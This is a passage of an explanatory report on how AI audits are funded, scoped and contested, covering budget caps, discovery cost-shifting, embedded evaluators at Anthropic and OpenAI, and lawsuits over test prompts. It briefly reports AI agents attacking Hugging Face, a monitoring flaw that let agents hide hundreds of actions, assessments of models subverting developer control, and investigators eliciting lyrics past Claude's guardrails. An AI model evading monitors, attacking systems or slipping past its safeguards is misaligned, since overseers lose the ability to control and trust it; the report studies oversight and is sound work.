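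| Cap on | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Matching an attacker's budget, or keeping to the auditor's own | Changes meaning when prices change |
| Queries | Short questions where the auditor needs a known sample size | One query may be a sentence or a day's work by an agent |
| Tokens | Repeating a test under the same conditions | Some models need many more tokens for the same work |
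| Hours | Meeting a decision date | The developer controls how fast the system runs |
| Stages | Questions whose cost nobody can predict | Causes delays, and someone must decide whether to continue |

A cap in money is the easiest to understand, but the audited company usually sets the price of using its model. If it doubles that price halfway through the audit, the auditor can run only half as many tests with the remaining money. The two sides can avoid this by fixing a price list in the agreement or by capping tokens instead. For one set of unsolved mathematics problems, for example, Epoch AI gives models four attempts at each problem, with one million output tokens per attempt (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

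If a developer caps an audit in hours without promising a minimum speed, the auditor doesn't know how many queries she can send. In one week, she can send about 100,000 at ten a minute, or 10 million at 1,000 a minute.

Capping both each attempt and the total often works best. The cap on each attempt stops one runaway agent from using up the budget, and the cap on the total protects whoever is paying. A cap on the total would also have reduced the damage from the theft of METR's key.

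Dividing the work into stages is the most useful cap when the auditor can't predict what she will find. She starts with a small test, and the result determines whether she does a larger one. *AI Audits* applies the same idea to legislation. Under one of its proposals, developers would publish a safety protocol, carry out yearly reviews and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. A regulator could order an outside evaluation only after a specified event, such as a safety incident, a major improvement in a model's abilities, or evidence that outsiders can't reproduce the developer's tests.

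Whatever the cap, the agreement needs a rule for extending it and a rule for reporting that the auditor reached it. For the agent test, Tern and Larch might agree on the following:

- Tern may spend up to $60,000 on computing, at Larch's public prices on the day they sign, and up to $300 on each attempt.
- If more than a quarter of the attempts run out of money, Tern may choose ten of them at random and repeat them at $1,500 each. Larch sets aside $15,000 for this at the start.
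- Any further extension needs Larch's consent. If Larch refuses, Tern says so in the report and gives Larch's reason.
- Tern reports how many attempts ran out of money, how many succeeded at $150 and at $300, and whether the model could see its remaining budget.

Comparing the results at $150 and $300 costs nothing extra, because Tern already has the records. If the number of successes doubles between the two, it would probably have kept rising beyond $300.

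### The dispute over query credits

In the newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI, the two sides argued in court about spending limits. The newspapers wanted to query OpenAI's models to find out how much of their journalism the models had memorised. In late 2024, OpenAI reportedly offered $15,000 of free query credits, valued at retail prices, and half price for any further credits. The New York Times reportedly estimated that it needed $800,000 of credits.

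Under OpenAI's offer, the free credits would have covered less than 2% of the claimed need. The remaining $785,000 at half price would have cost the newspapers $392,500.

Whether half price was generous depends on what the queries cost OpenAI. A retail price has to cover research, training, sales staff and profit as well as computing, while the cost of answering one more query is mainly electricity and machine time. That extra query costs very little if the machines would otherwise be idle, but nearly the retail price if they are full, because it displaces a paying customer.

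If the real cost was 30% of retail, answering $800,000 worth of queries would have cost OpenAI $240,000, and it would have collected $392,500 from its opponents. OpenAI would have made money from being examined if its real cost was below about 49% of retail, and would have paid for part of the newspapers' evidence if it was higher.

Outsiders can't easily find the real cost, but they can estimate it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that anyone can run a model with public weights, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of the hardware. A judge could ask what vendors charge to run a public model of similar size. The developer would have to tell at least the judge or a neutral expert the size of its model, which it may consider a trade secret.

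Waiting for prices to fall would not have helped the newspapers much. The price of a given level of ability drops quickly, but mostly because newer models are cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where a developer changed the price of an existing closed model. A claimant who has to test the specific model she accuses of copying her work can't switch to a cheaper one.

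OpenAI also had a reasonable worry, because a side that doesn't pay for its queries has no reason to economise, and $800,000 was the newspapers' own estimate. An expert could have spent the first $15,000 measuring how often the models reproduced a random sample of articles. That would have given both sides some evidence about what the next $100,000 was likely to reveal.

The court replaced the limit on money with a limit on time. In a later letter to the judge, the News Plaintiffs (2025) say the court ordered OpenAI to provide one week of free searches, and report that they inspected OpenAI's commercial models on the court's terms. With a time limit, nobody had to work out the real cost of a query, and the newspapers had a reason to plan their searches carefully. But using $800,000 of credits in a week would have meant spending about $4,800 an hour, day and night, so the value of the week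 depended on how fast OpenAI let them search.

In the same letter, the newspapers asked for access to another model, Deucalion, which Microsoft had adapted from an OpenAI model and used in its Copilot chatbot. They did not ask for more time on the other models. They argued that Microsoft had not explained why providing access to Deucalion would be too burdensome.

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, list computing power among seven resources that AI companies have and their opponents often lack. A claimant who can't afford to query a model gains little from access to it, so a ruling on who pays can determine whether she has any evidence. Like Goyal and colleagues, they argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another, so a developer that wants to protect its model's internals may benefit from offering free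 queries instead.

### Who pays in a lawsuit

In American federal courts, the party that produces evidence normally pays for producing it, even if that party wins. The best-known exceptions come from Zubulake v. UBS Warburg, a discrimination case from 2003. Laura Zubulake, a former saleswoman at the bank, wanted old emails stored on backup tapes that were slow and expensive to search, and UBS wanted her to pay for the search.

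Judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that a court should consider cost-shifting only when electronic evidence is hard to reach, as it was on the tapes. She then listed seven factors, in roughly descending order of importance:

1. how closely the request targets relevant information
2. whether the information is available elsewhere
3. the total cost, compared with the amount in dispute
4. the total cost, compared with each side's resources
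5. each side's ability to control the cost, and its incentive to do so
6. the importance of the issues in the case
7. how much each side would benefit from the information

Before applying the factors, Scheindlin ordered UBS to restore five tapes that Zubulake chose, at UBS's expense. Restoring and searching them cost about $11,500, or about $19,000 including review by lawyers and paralegals, and turned up around 600 relevant emails. UBS estimated that restoring and searching the other 72 tapes would cost about $166,000, and that reviewing the results would cost another $108,000. Scheindlin ordered Zubulake to pay a quarter of the $166,000, or about $41,000, and UBS to pay the rest, including the full cost of review.

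The sample provided evidence of what was on the tapes. Until then, UBS could claim that they contained little of use, and Zubulake that they would prove her case. But Zubulake picked the tapes and presumably chose the most promising ones, so a random sample would have given a better estimate of what the remaining tapes contained. Her selection was better for finding out whether the tapes contained anything important.

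The factors only partly fit AI queries. A commercial model that answers millions of customers a day is easy to access, so under Zubulake the developer would probably pay. A retired model that engineers must reload onto scarce hardware looks more like a backup tape. Querying a model also differs from searching old tapes because it generates something new rather than retrieving evidence that already exists.

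The fifth factor may be the most useful for AI cases. The requesting party controls the number of queries, and the developer controls the price of each one. If the developer provides a fixed amount free and then charges its real cost, both sides have a reason to avoid waste. If it charged retail prices from the start, it would have a reason to welcome unnecessary queries.

The federal rules give judges broad discretion to order such arrangements. Under Rule 26(b)(2)(B), a party need not initially provide electronic information that is not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost, but a judge can still order it for good cause and attach conditions, including payment. Since 2015, Rule 26(c)(1)(B) has also stated explicitly that a protective order may allocate the expenses of discovery. The committee that drafted the change warned that it should not make cost-shifting common, and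 that courts should continue to assume that the responding party ordinarily pays.

### Paying for monitors and ordered reviews

A court or regulator may also appoint someone to examine a company at the company's expense. The examiner then has little reason to limit her hours, and the company can't dismiss her for charging too much.

In 2013, after finding that Apple had conspired to fix the price of e-books, a federal judge appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer, to monitor the company's compliance with competition law. He charged $1,100 an hour plus a 15% administrative fee, and Apple objected to his first bill of about $138,000 for two weeks' work. At that rate, a year would have cost about $3.6 million, which Apple could easily afford but a smaller company might not.

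When a federal judge appoints a special master, an outsider who handles part of a case, Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the judge to consider whether the likely expense is fair to the parties and to protect them against unreasonable cost or delay. The appointment order must state how the master will be paid. In dividing the bill, the judge considers the amount in dispute, the parties' means and whether one side is more responsible for the need for a master.

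The US Justice Department adopted stricter controls in May 2025 for monitors in its Criminal Division's corporate cases. The controls cap the monitor's hourly rates, require the department to approve a budget, and require the monitor, the company and the department to meet at least twice a year. The budget matters more than the hourly cap, because a monitor with a low rate and unlimited hours can still run up a large bill.

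Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to accept a review by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". Either the firm hires the expert with the regulator's approval, or the regulator hires the expert directly. The firm pays in both cases, but the regulator's choice between them affects who instructs the expert, and therefore how much influence the firm has over the expert.

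AI developers will face similar bills if embedded evaluators become common. Three evaluators working 220 days a year at $1,500 a day would cost about $1 million, excluding computing. An annual budget would suit routine monitoring, and a separate reserve would cover incidents, with no developer veto over its use. Without the reserve, the evaluators might have no money left when an incident occurs.

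## How cooperative evaluation differs from testing in litigation

A developer can usually withdraw from a voluntary evaluation but not from a lawsuit, and most other differences between the two follow from this.

| | Evaluation by agreement | Testing in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The evaluator and the developer, by negotiation | The two sides, through their claims and defences |
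| What compels access | Only the contract | Discovery rules and court orders |
| Whom the expert serves | Her own organisation and, in principle, the public | The side that hired her, though she must testify truthfully |
| Who sees the method | The developer, and readers of the report in part | The other side, if she testifies |
| What the public can read | Whatever the developer doesn't redact | Court filings, except what the judge seals |
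| How long it takes | Days to months | Often years |
| What a refusal costs | Bad publicity, if the evaluator can disclose it | Legal costs, and sometimes the case |

Under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can penalize a party that disobeys a discovery order by making it pay the other side's expenses, treating a disputed fact as proven, or deciding the case against it. If a developer turns an evaluator away, the evaluator can only tell the public, and her contract may forbid that.

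An expert hired to testify must normally provide a written report stating her reasons, the data she considered and her fee. An expert who only advises the lawyers usually doesn't have to disclose anything. A litigant can therefore run many tests in private and present only the ones that help its case. This is much harder for an evaluator who has promised to publish her methods.

Lawsuits are also slow. The music publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2023 waited until May 2025 for a judge to decide how many user conversations they could sample.

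### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by querying a finished model. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and has continuing access to its systems and staff.

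Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, six days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators. Accenture will test models and safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators are to have access "comparable to an employee's", so they can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic expects to work with several evaluators at once, and the deal is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

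Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It will choose its own priorities within agreed limits.
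- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

Critics replied that this fell well short of the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI answered that the assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

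Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some assessment teams. That restriction seems easier to defend than the limits on interviews, since a company has good reason to screen visitors who will see its most sensitive systems. But if the company also chooses the interviewees, assessors will have trouble finding problems that it doesn't know about or doesn't want found. OpenAI could keep the screening and let assessors pick interviewees at random from the relevant teams.

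Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

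### Disputes over publication

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October report based partly on unnamed sources, cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

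Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

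The companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. They have discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Either measure would protect secrets without changing the report. But an employee who sits in on interviews may discourage frank answers, and a ban on working at two laboratories at once would further limit the already small supply of evaluators. Neither measure helps when the secret is the evidence, as when a confidential training method explains why a model learned to deceive.

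A pilot at OpenAI last summer shows how little of an evaluation the public may see. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

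Some secrecy was sensible because a full account of the flaws could have helped attackers or the agents themselves. But the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

The November agreements are better on this point. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can likewise explain how redactions limit its findings, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm a statement.

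Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model. Under the same terms, METR could not have published what it found about that model. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will at least read them.

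### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

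OpenAI denies the allegations. It says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. Neither side has publicly given enough detail for outsiders to judge who is right.

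The three researchers warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds, because other employees may not know which conversations broke the rules. Balesni and Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR, but in November it named METR as one of its four assessors. An audit agreement could reassure staff by stating what they may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

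### Money and independence

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Together, that is about $400 million a year, enough to pay about 1,200 evaluators $1,500 a day for 220 days. Much of it will presumably go to computing and training, but the sum is very large for a field made up mostly of small non-profits.

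Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter argues that evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, and no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture may struggle to meet the condition about other business because it helps businesses and governments adopt AI.

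METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic has discussed having METR take part in embedded evaluation at METR's own expense. Transluce is also taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot. However, OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and supplied METR's query credits for the Hugging Face investigation. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

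An evaluator who refuses payment from a developer avoids one source of pressure but still needs the developer's permission to return. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new register of AI auditors, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* also quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators. This would stop a developer from cutting an evaluator's income after a harsh report, but the developer could still deny the evaluator further access unless the law required it.

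In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl argues that a market of licensed auditors would reward speed and low cost. If developers choose their own auditors, strict auditors lose business to those that do the legal minimum quickly. He compares this market to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which banks paid to rate packages of loans. A bank that didn't like a rating could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government approval too, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival.

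Customers don't necessarily demand strict audits. A building's buyer wants it to survive a fire and so has a reason to favour strict inspection. But Scholl points out that a company buying an AI system may prefer a lightly audited one with more features, because other people would bear much of the harm if it went wrong.

Supporters of licensed verifiers have a partial answer. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, wants governments to set the required level of safety and licensed organisations to establish whether a system meets it. This is meant to keep political disputes out of technical findings. Verifiers would compete to develop better tests, and those that failed to ensure the required safety could lose their licences. A related proposal from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would also let verifiers penalise developers, so they could sanction a client without dropping it.

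The threat of losing a licence does little to deter bad audits if the only sign of one is a disaster that may be ten years away. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is meant to improve the tests. That seems too pessimistic, because auditors could still compete on skill. A licensing body could give them models with deliberately planted flaws, as researchers do in auditing games, and assign more work to those that find the flaws. However, the planted flaws might not resemble real ones.

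### The fight over the publishers' test prompts

In a lawsuit, the tester may be the one who wants to keep the results secret. The publishers who sued Anthropic claim that it trained its Claude models on their song lyrics and that Claude reproduces the lyrics for users. Before suing, their investigators sent Claude many prompts, and the complaint cited some that had produced lyrics. The publishers gave Anthropic nearly 5,000 prompts with Claude's replies, which they said were all they had relied on. Anthropic also wanted the remaining prompts and replies, including those where Claude had not produced lyrics.

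The publishers invoked work-product protection, which shields material that lawyers or their clients prepare for a lawsuit. The protection is nearly absolute for a lawyer's own opinions and strategy. Without it, lawyers would have a reason to stop testing once they had a few good examples, because any failed test would help the other side.

In Tremblay v. OpenAI, another copyright case, a district judge ruled in 2024 that prompts written by lawyers were protected as opinion rather than plain fact, because they revealed the lawyers' thinking about how to question ChatGPT.

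A party can lose the protection if it uses some of its material against the other side while withholding the rest. The other side then gets only what it needs to correct the unfair advantage. Anthropic argued that the publishers had done this by alleging that Claude produced infringing lyrics easily and on a massive scale, because the allegation would fail if each success had taken hundreds of attempts.

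In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused Anthropic's request for the investigators' prompts. The *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) explains that the complaint had cited the prompts only as examples, and that it was too early to know how the publishers would try to prove the broader allegations. The request also covered every prompt, whether or not the investigators were trying to obtain lyrics. But she refused it "without prejudice", so Anthropic could submit a narrower request.

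By October, the publishers' plans were clearer. They intended to argue that Claude's guardrails didn't work, partly because their own investigators had obtained lyrics after Anthropic introduced them. Van Keulen ruled on 12 October that Anthropic must in fairness be able to show how often the guardrails had held. According to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court’s October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), the publishers had to disclose three counts from a large random sample of Claude conversations:

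- how many of the conversations came from the publishers or their agents
- how many of those produced song lyrics
- how many triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed to produce lyrics

The number of failed attempts matters because a list of successes is compatible with almost any success rate. Suppose an investigator shows the court 50 prompts that produced lyrics. The guardrails failed most of the time if she made 60 attempts, but they stopped more than 99.9% of her attempts if she made 60,000.

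The counts can mislead too. If she failed 900 times while experimenting and then found a wording that worked 100 times in a row, her overall success rate was 10%, but anyone who knew the wording would succeed almost every time. Anthropic would emphasise the 10%, while the publishers would emphasise the last 100 attempts. The success rate matters less for some claims, since a single reply may be enough to show that Claude can reproduce a particular song.

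Anthropic presumably already had many of the disputed conversations in its records, mixed in with those of other users. It asked for the investigators' usernames and email addresses to find those conversations. Van Keulen refused because this information would have given Anthropic "the key" to the prompts themselves.

The two sides soon returned to court over a separate set of about 15,000 conversations, which Anthropic had found by searching for the titles and lyrics of songs in the case. Anthropic wanted the same three counts for this set. The publishers objected that it was not a random sample, so the figures would be weak evidence of Claude's usual behaviour, and that counts from a smaller set might help Anthropic identify their secret prompts. Anthropic replied that the publishers meant to use the set as evidence against its guardrails and could explain the set's limits to the jury.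 Van Keulen granted Anthropic's request, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic*.

An evaluator who works by agreement can avoid most of this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting every result. She may also keep her prompts secret, but mainly to stop the developer from training the model to pass. Litigation has one advantage over most cooperative work, which is that each side pays people to look for mistakes in the other's testing. When an evaluator publishes a report based on confidential evidence, the developer is often the only other party who can check it, and the developer has little reason to point out findings that are too favourable.

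### Cooperative reports in court

Someone who sues a developer may want to use an evaluator's report as evidence. Unless an exception applies, American courts generally exclude such a report as hearsay if the claimant offers it to prove that its contents are true. The claimant can instead call the evaluator to testify about the findings, but must then show that the evaluator's methods were reliable. The claimant's expert can also rely on the report if experts in the field reasonably would. The developer will have more trouble keeping the findings out of evidence if it has publicly endorsed them.

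Confidentiality terms that suit an audit can make its conclusions harder to support in litigation. In last summer's pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators worked on company devices that never left the premises, so they might be unable to produce the data behind their conclusions. But the developer still has the data, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't by itself protect documents from discovery. A judge would more likely order the developer to produce them and restrict who can read them. A private 61-page report could therefore be more useful to a claimant than the published summary.

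In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's public report on the attack would at least help California's lawyers decide which records to request.

A cautious company lawyer who fears lawsuits might advise a narrower scope, an oral briefing instead of a written report, and fewer interviews. A claimant can often use an employee's remarks about her own work as evidence against her employer, which gives a company another reason to approve interviewees in advance. There is little direct evidence that fear of lawsuits leads companies to restrict audits in these ways, and AI companies mostly cite secrecy and security as the reasons for their limits. OpenAI announced its four assessors in the same week that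 California sued, so the threat of litigation doesn't prevent all voluntary access, though it may still narrow the terms.

A developer expecting a lawsuit could also have its lawyers commission an audit and then claim work-product protection for the results. But it would face the publishers' problem in reverse. If it showed the court a favourable audit as proof that its safeguards worked, the claimant could argue that fairness required it to disclose how many other audits were unfavourable.

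The federal rules of evidence give some protection to developers that fix what an audit finds. A claimant can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the developer was negligent, although many courts will admit the investigation that led to the repair as evidence. In California, a jury could hear that a company passed a qualifying audit under SB 813 and still find it liable.

The proposals from Fathom and Hadfield and Clark would go further by partly protecting verified developers from certain kinds of liability. Stronger protection would persuade more companies to volunteer, but it would also make a lenient auditor more valuable to them, worsening the problem that Scholl describes. Under California's weaker version, the claimant can still challenge a lenient audit in court, so a developer has some reason to pay for a thorough one.

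## How courts decide whether a requested inspection is proportionate

Anthropic and the music publishers disputed whether the law protected certain prompts from disclosure. In many other cases, the evidence has no such protection, and the two sides disagree about whether it is worth the trouble of producing. A federal judge decides this under Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which allows discovery of unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges have had to consider proportionality since 1983, according to Advocate Magazine's *Proportionality and necessity under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)*, but a 2015 amendment put it back into the definition of what a party may ask for.

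### The six factors

The rule has six factors, listed in full in CCBJ, a magazine for company lawyers. They are not ranked by importance (Allman, 2020), so judges have a lot of freedom in weighing them.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a travel agency's booking records. The agency sues the developer for $400,000, claiming that the agent often deletes files without permission. The agency asks to run the same version of the agent on 500 similar tasks, which would cost the developer about $10,000 in computing and take an engineer a week. It also asks for a copy of the model's weights.

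| Factor | 500 test runs | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the issues | Greater if many other businesses use the agent | The same |
| Amount in dispute | Computing would cost 2.5% of the claim | A leak could cost far more than the claim |
| Relative access to information | Only the developer still has that version | The same |
| Resources of each side | The developer can easily afford the runs | The agency would need costly machines and specialists |
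| Importance of the evidence | Measures how often the agent deletes files | Adds little unless an expert can trace the deletions to something inside the model |
| Burden against likely benefit | Small burden, useful answer | Large burden, doubtful answer |

A judge would probably allow the runs and refuse the weights. The developer's wealth makes the runs easier to justify, but the committee that drafted the rule warned that wealth does not justify unlimited requests. The third factor, new in 2015, often helps claimants in AI cases because the committee accepted that the side with most of the information will often bear more of the burden.

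The last factor depends on an estimate of the burden, which usually comes from the side that wants to avoid it. Cen and colleagues describe a lawsuit over MiDAS, a Michigan system that automatically accused people of unemployment fraud. The state's auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 of these accusations and found no fraud in 93% of them. In the lawsuit, the state agency proposed to produce claimants' records by opening them screen by screen, printing each page and scanning the printouts. The contractors defending the lawsuit, who also wanted the records, replied that a single database query would extract them. The judge couldn't settle the technical question without IT staff from both sides, but made clear that the agency could not base its estimate of the burden on the most laborious method.

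A judge in an AI case can test a developer's estimate of the work an inspection would take by asking how its own engineers would do the job. If they routinely reload old models to compare them with new ones, the developer should explain why reloading one for the court would take three months.

### Kadrey v. Meta

In Kadrey v. Meta, thirteen authors claim that Meta used pirated copies of their books to train its Llama models. They asked for all documents about Meta's efforts to stop Llama from reproducing copyrighted text, and at first sought what Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson called a "staggering" amount of training data. They later replaced the training data request with four narrower ones. Hixson ruled on these in January 2025 in *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

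Hixson ordered Meta to produce the datasets it had used to fine-tune Llama to respect intellectual property. The authors suspected that these datasets contained passages from their books, which would be additional copies. Meta denied it. A Meta engineer's testimony was ambiguous but suggested that the company had drawn on parts of the disputed collections to make the datasets, and Hixson thought this was enough. Meta also argued that any such copies would only repeat the pre-training data it had already produced. Hixson accepted that this appeared true, but ruled that the authors could investigate their whole claim, not just most of it.

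However, he refused their request for the raw data Meta had used to make the fine-tuning datasets. He relied on Meta's paper about Llama 2, which describes setting aside millions of examples from outside sources and using 27,540 better ones. He concluded from this that the raw data was "massive compared to the datasets actually used" and "of dubious value".

This part of the ruling saved Meta considerable work and probably did the authors suing Meta little harm, since they already had the pre-training data. But its reasoning is harder to defend than its result. In its paper, Meta compared data it had rejected with data it had kept, while the authors wanted the sources of the data it had kept. Meta also judged examples by how well they taught a chatbot to hold a conversation. A pirated novel could be useless for that purpose and still be excellent evidence of copying. Cen and colleagues object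 that the court based its view of the burden on a description that only Meta could write.

Hixson could easily have obtained firmer evidence by requiring Meta to declare formally the size and origin of the raw data. He set a similar requirement for another dataset, giving Meta seven days to declare formally whether it had used the data for intellectual-property training.

Courts can also reject a developer's own request as disproportionate. OpenAI asked authors who were suing it for a broad set of material from the Kadrey case. The judge refused because he couldn't see why OpenAI needed it, why it wouldn't duplicate other evidence, or how the burden on the authors would be proportional, according to Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight*.

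### The circular problem

A claimant has to justify her request for access, but the evidence that would justify it is often inside the system she wants to examine. The developer can object that she is only guessing, and can keep her from getting that evidence by refusing access. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22", and use the term "privatization of proof" for the control over evidence that this situation gives private companies.

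Derek Mobley is suing Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants. He and his fellow plaintiffs asked for the data Workday had used to test its tool for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday's own fact sheet described statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer. The plaintiffs also asked for records of how applicants had fared. Workday said these belonged to its customers, and the customers sent the plaintiffs back to Workday.

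If courts accept such answers too easily, a company is better off never testing its system for bias, because then it has nothing to disclose.

In a case against the insurer State Farm, the court limited the first stage of discovery to identifying the company's automated tools. State Farm's lawyers objected to questions about how the tools worked because those belonged to a later stage. The company then argued that the evidence already gathered showed that the case couldn't proceed as a class action. The court rejected that argument in June 2025 and let discovery continue.

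Claimants can sometimes get discovery without already having the evidence they seek. Hixson recognised that the Kadrey plaintiffs could not prove what was in datasets they had never seen. To get discovery, they had to show only that it was worthwhile, not prove their case, and one engineer's ambiguous testimony was enough. So a claimant can often start with a cheap step, such as a sworn interview, and use the answers to justify a more expensive one. Mobley's case survived an early motion to dismiss partly because one of his rejections came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had read the application.

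This approach depends on getting complete answers to the cheap questions. In Kadrey, a Meta representative testified that the company could not find evidence of what it had downloaded from a pirate library. Meta did not produce logs of 2022 downloads until April 2025. The authors suing Meta learned about two internal databases that recorded how it approved its data sources only because another document linked to them. The court allowed more discovery in November 2025, five months after Meta won its argument that training on the books was fair use.

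### The TrueAllele cases

Criminal courts have faced the circular problem for more than fifteen years in cases involving TrueAllele. This program compares a suspect's DNA with a sample that may contain several people's DNA, and calculates how strongly the sample points to the suspect. Defendants have repeatedly asked for its source code to look for mistakes, but its maker, Cybergenetics, treats the code as a trade secret.

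In People v. Superior Court (Chubbs), a California trial judge ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2015. According to Cen and colleagues, the appeals court thought the defence already understood the program's method, which patents and published articles explained, and so had not shown a need for the code. The court also relied on validation studies and on testimony by Mark Perlin, who had developed the program and had a financial interest in it.

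This reasoning is flawed because a sound method can have a faulty implementation. A description of the method shows what the programmers meant to do, but not whether they did it.

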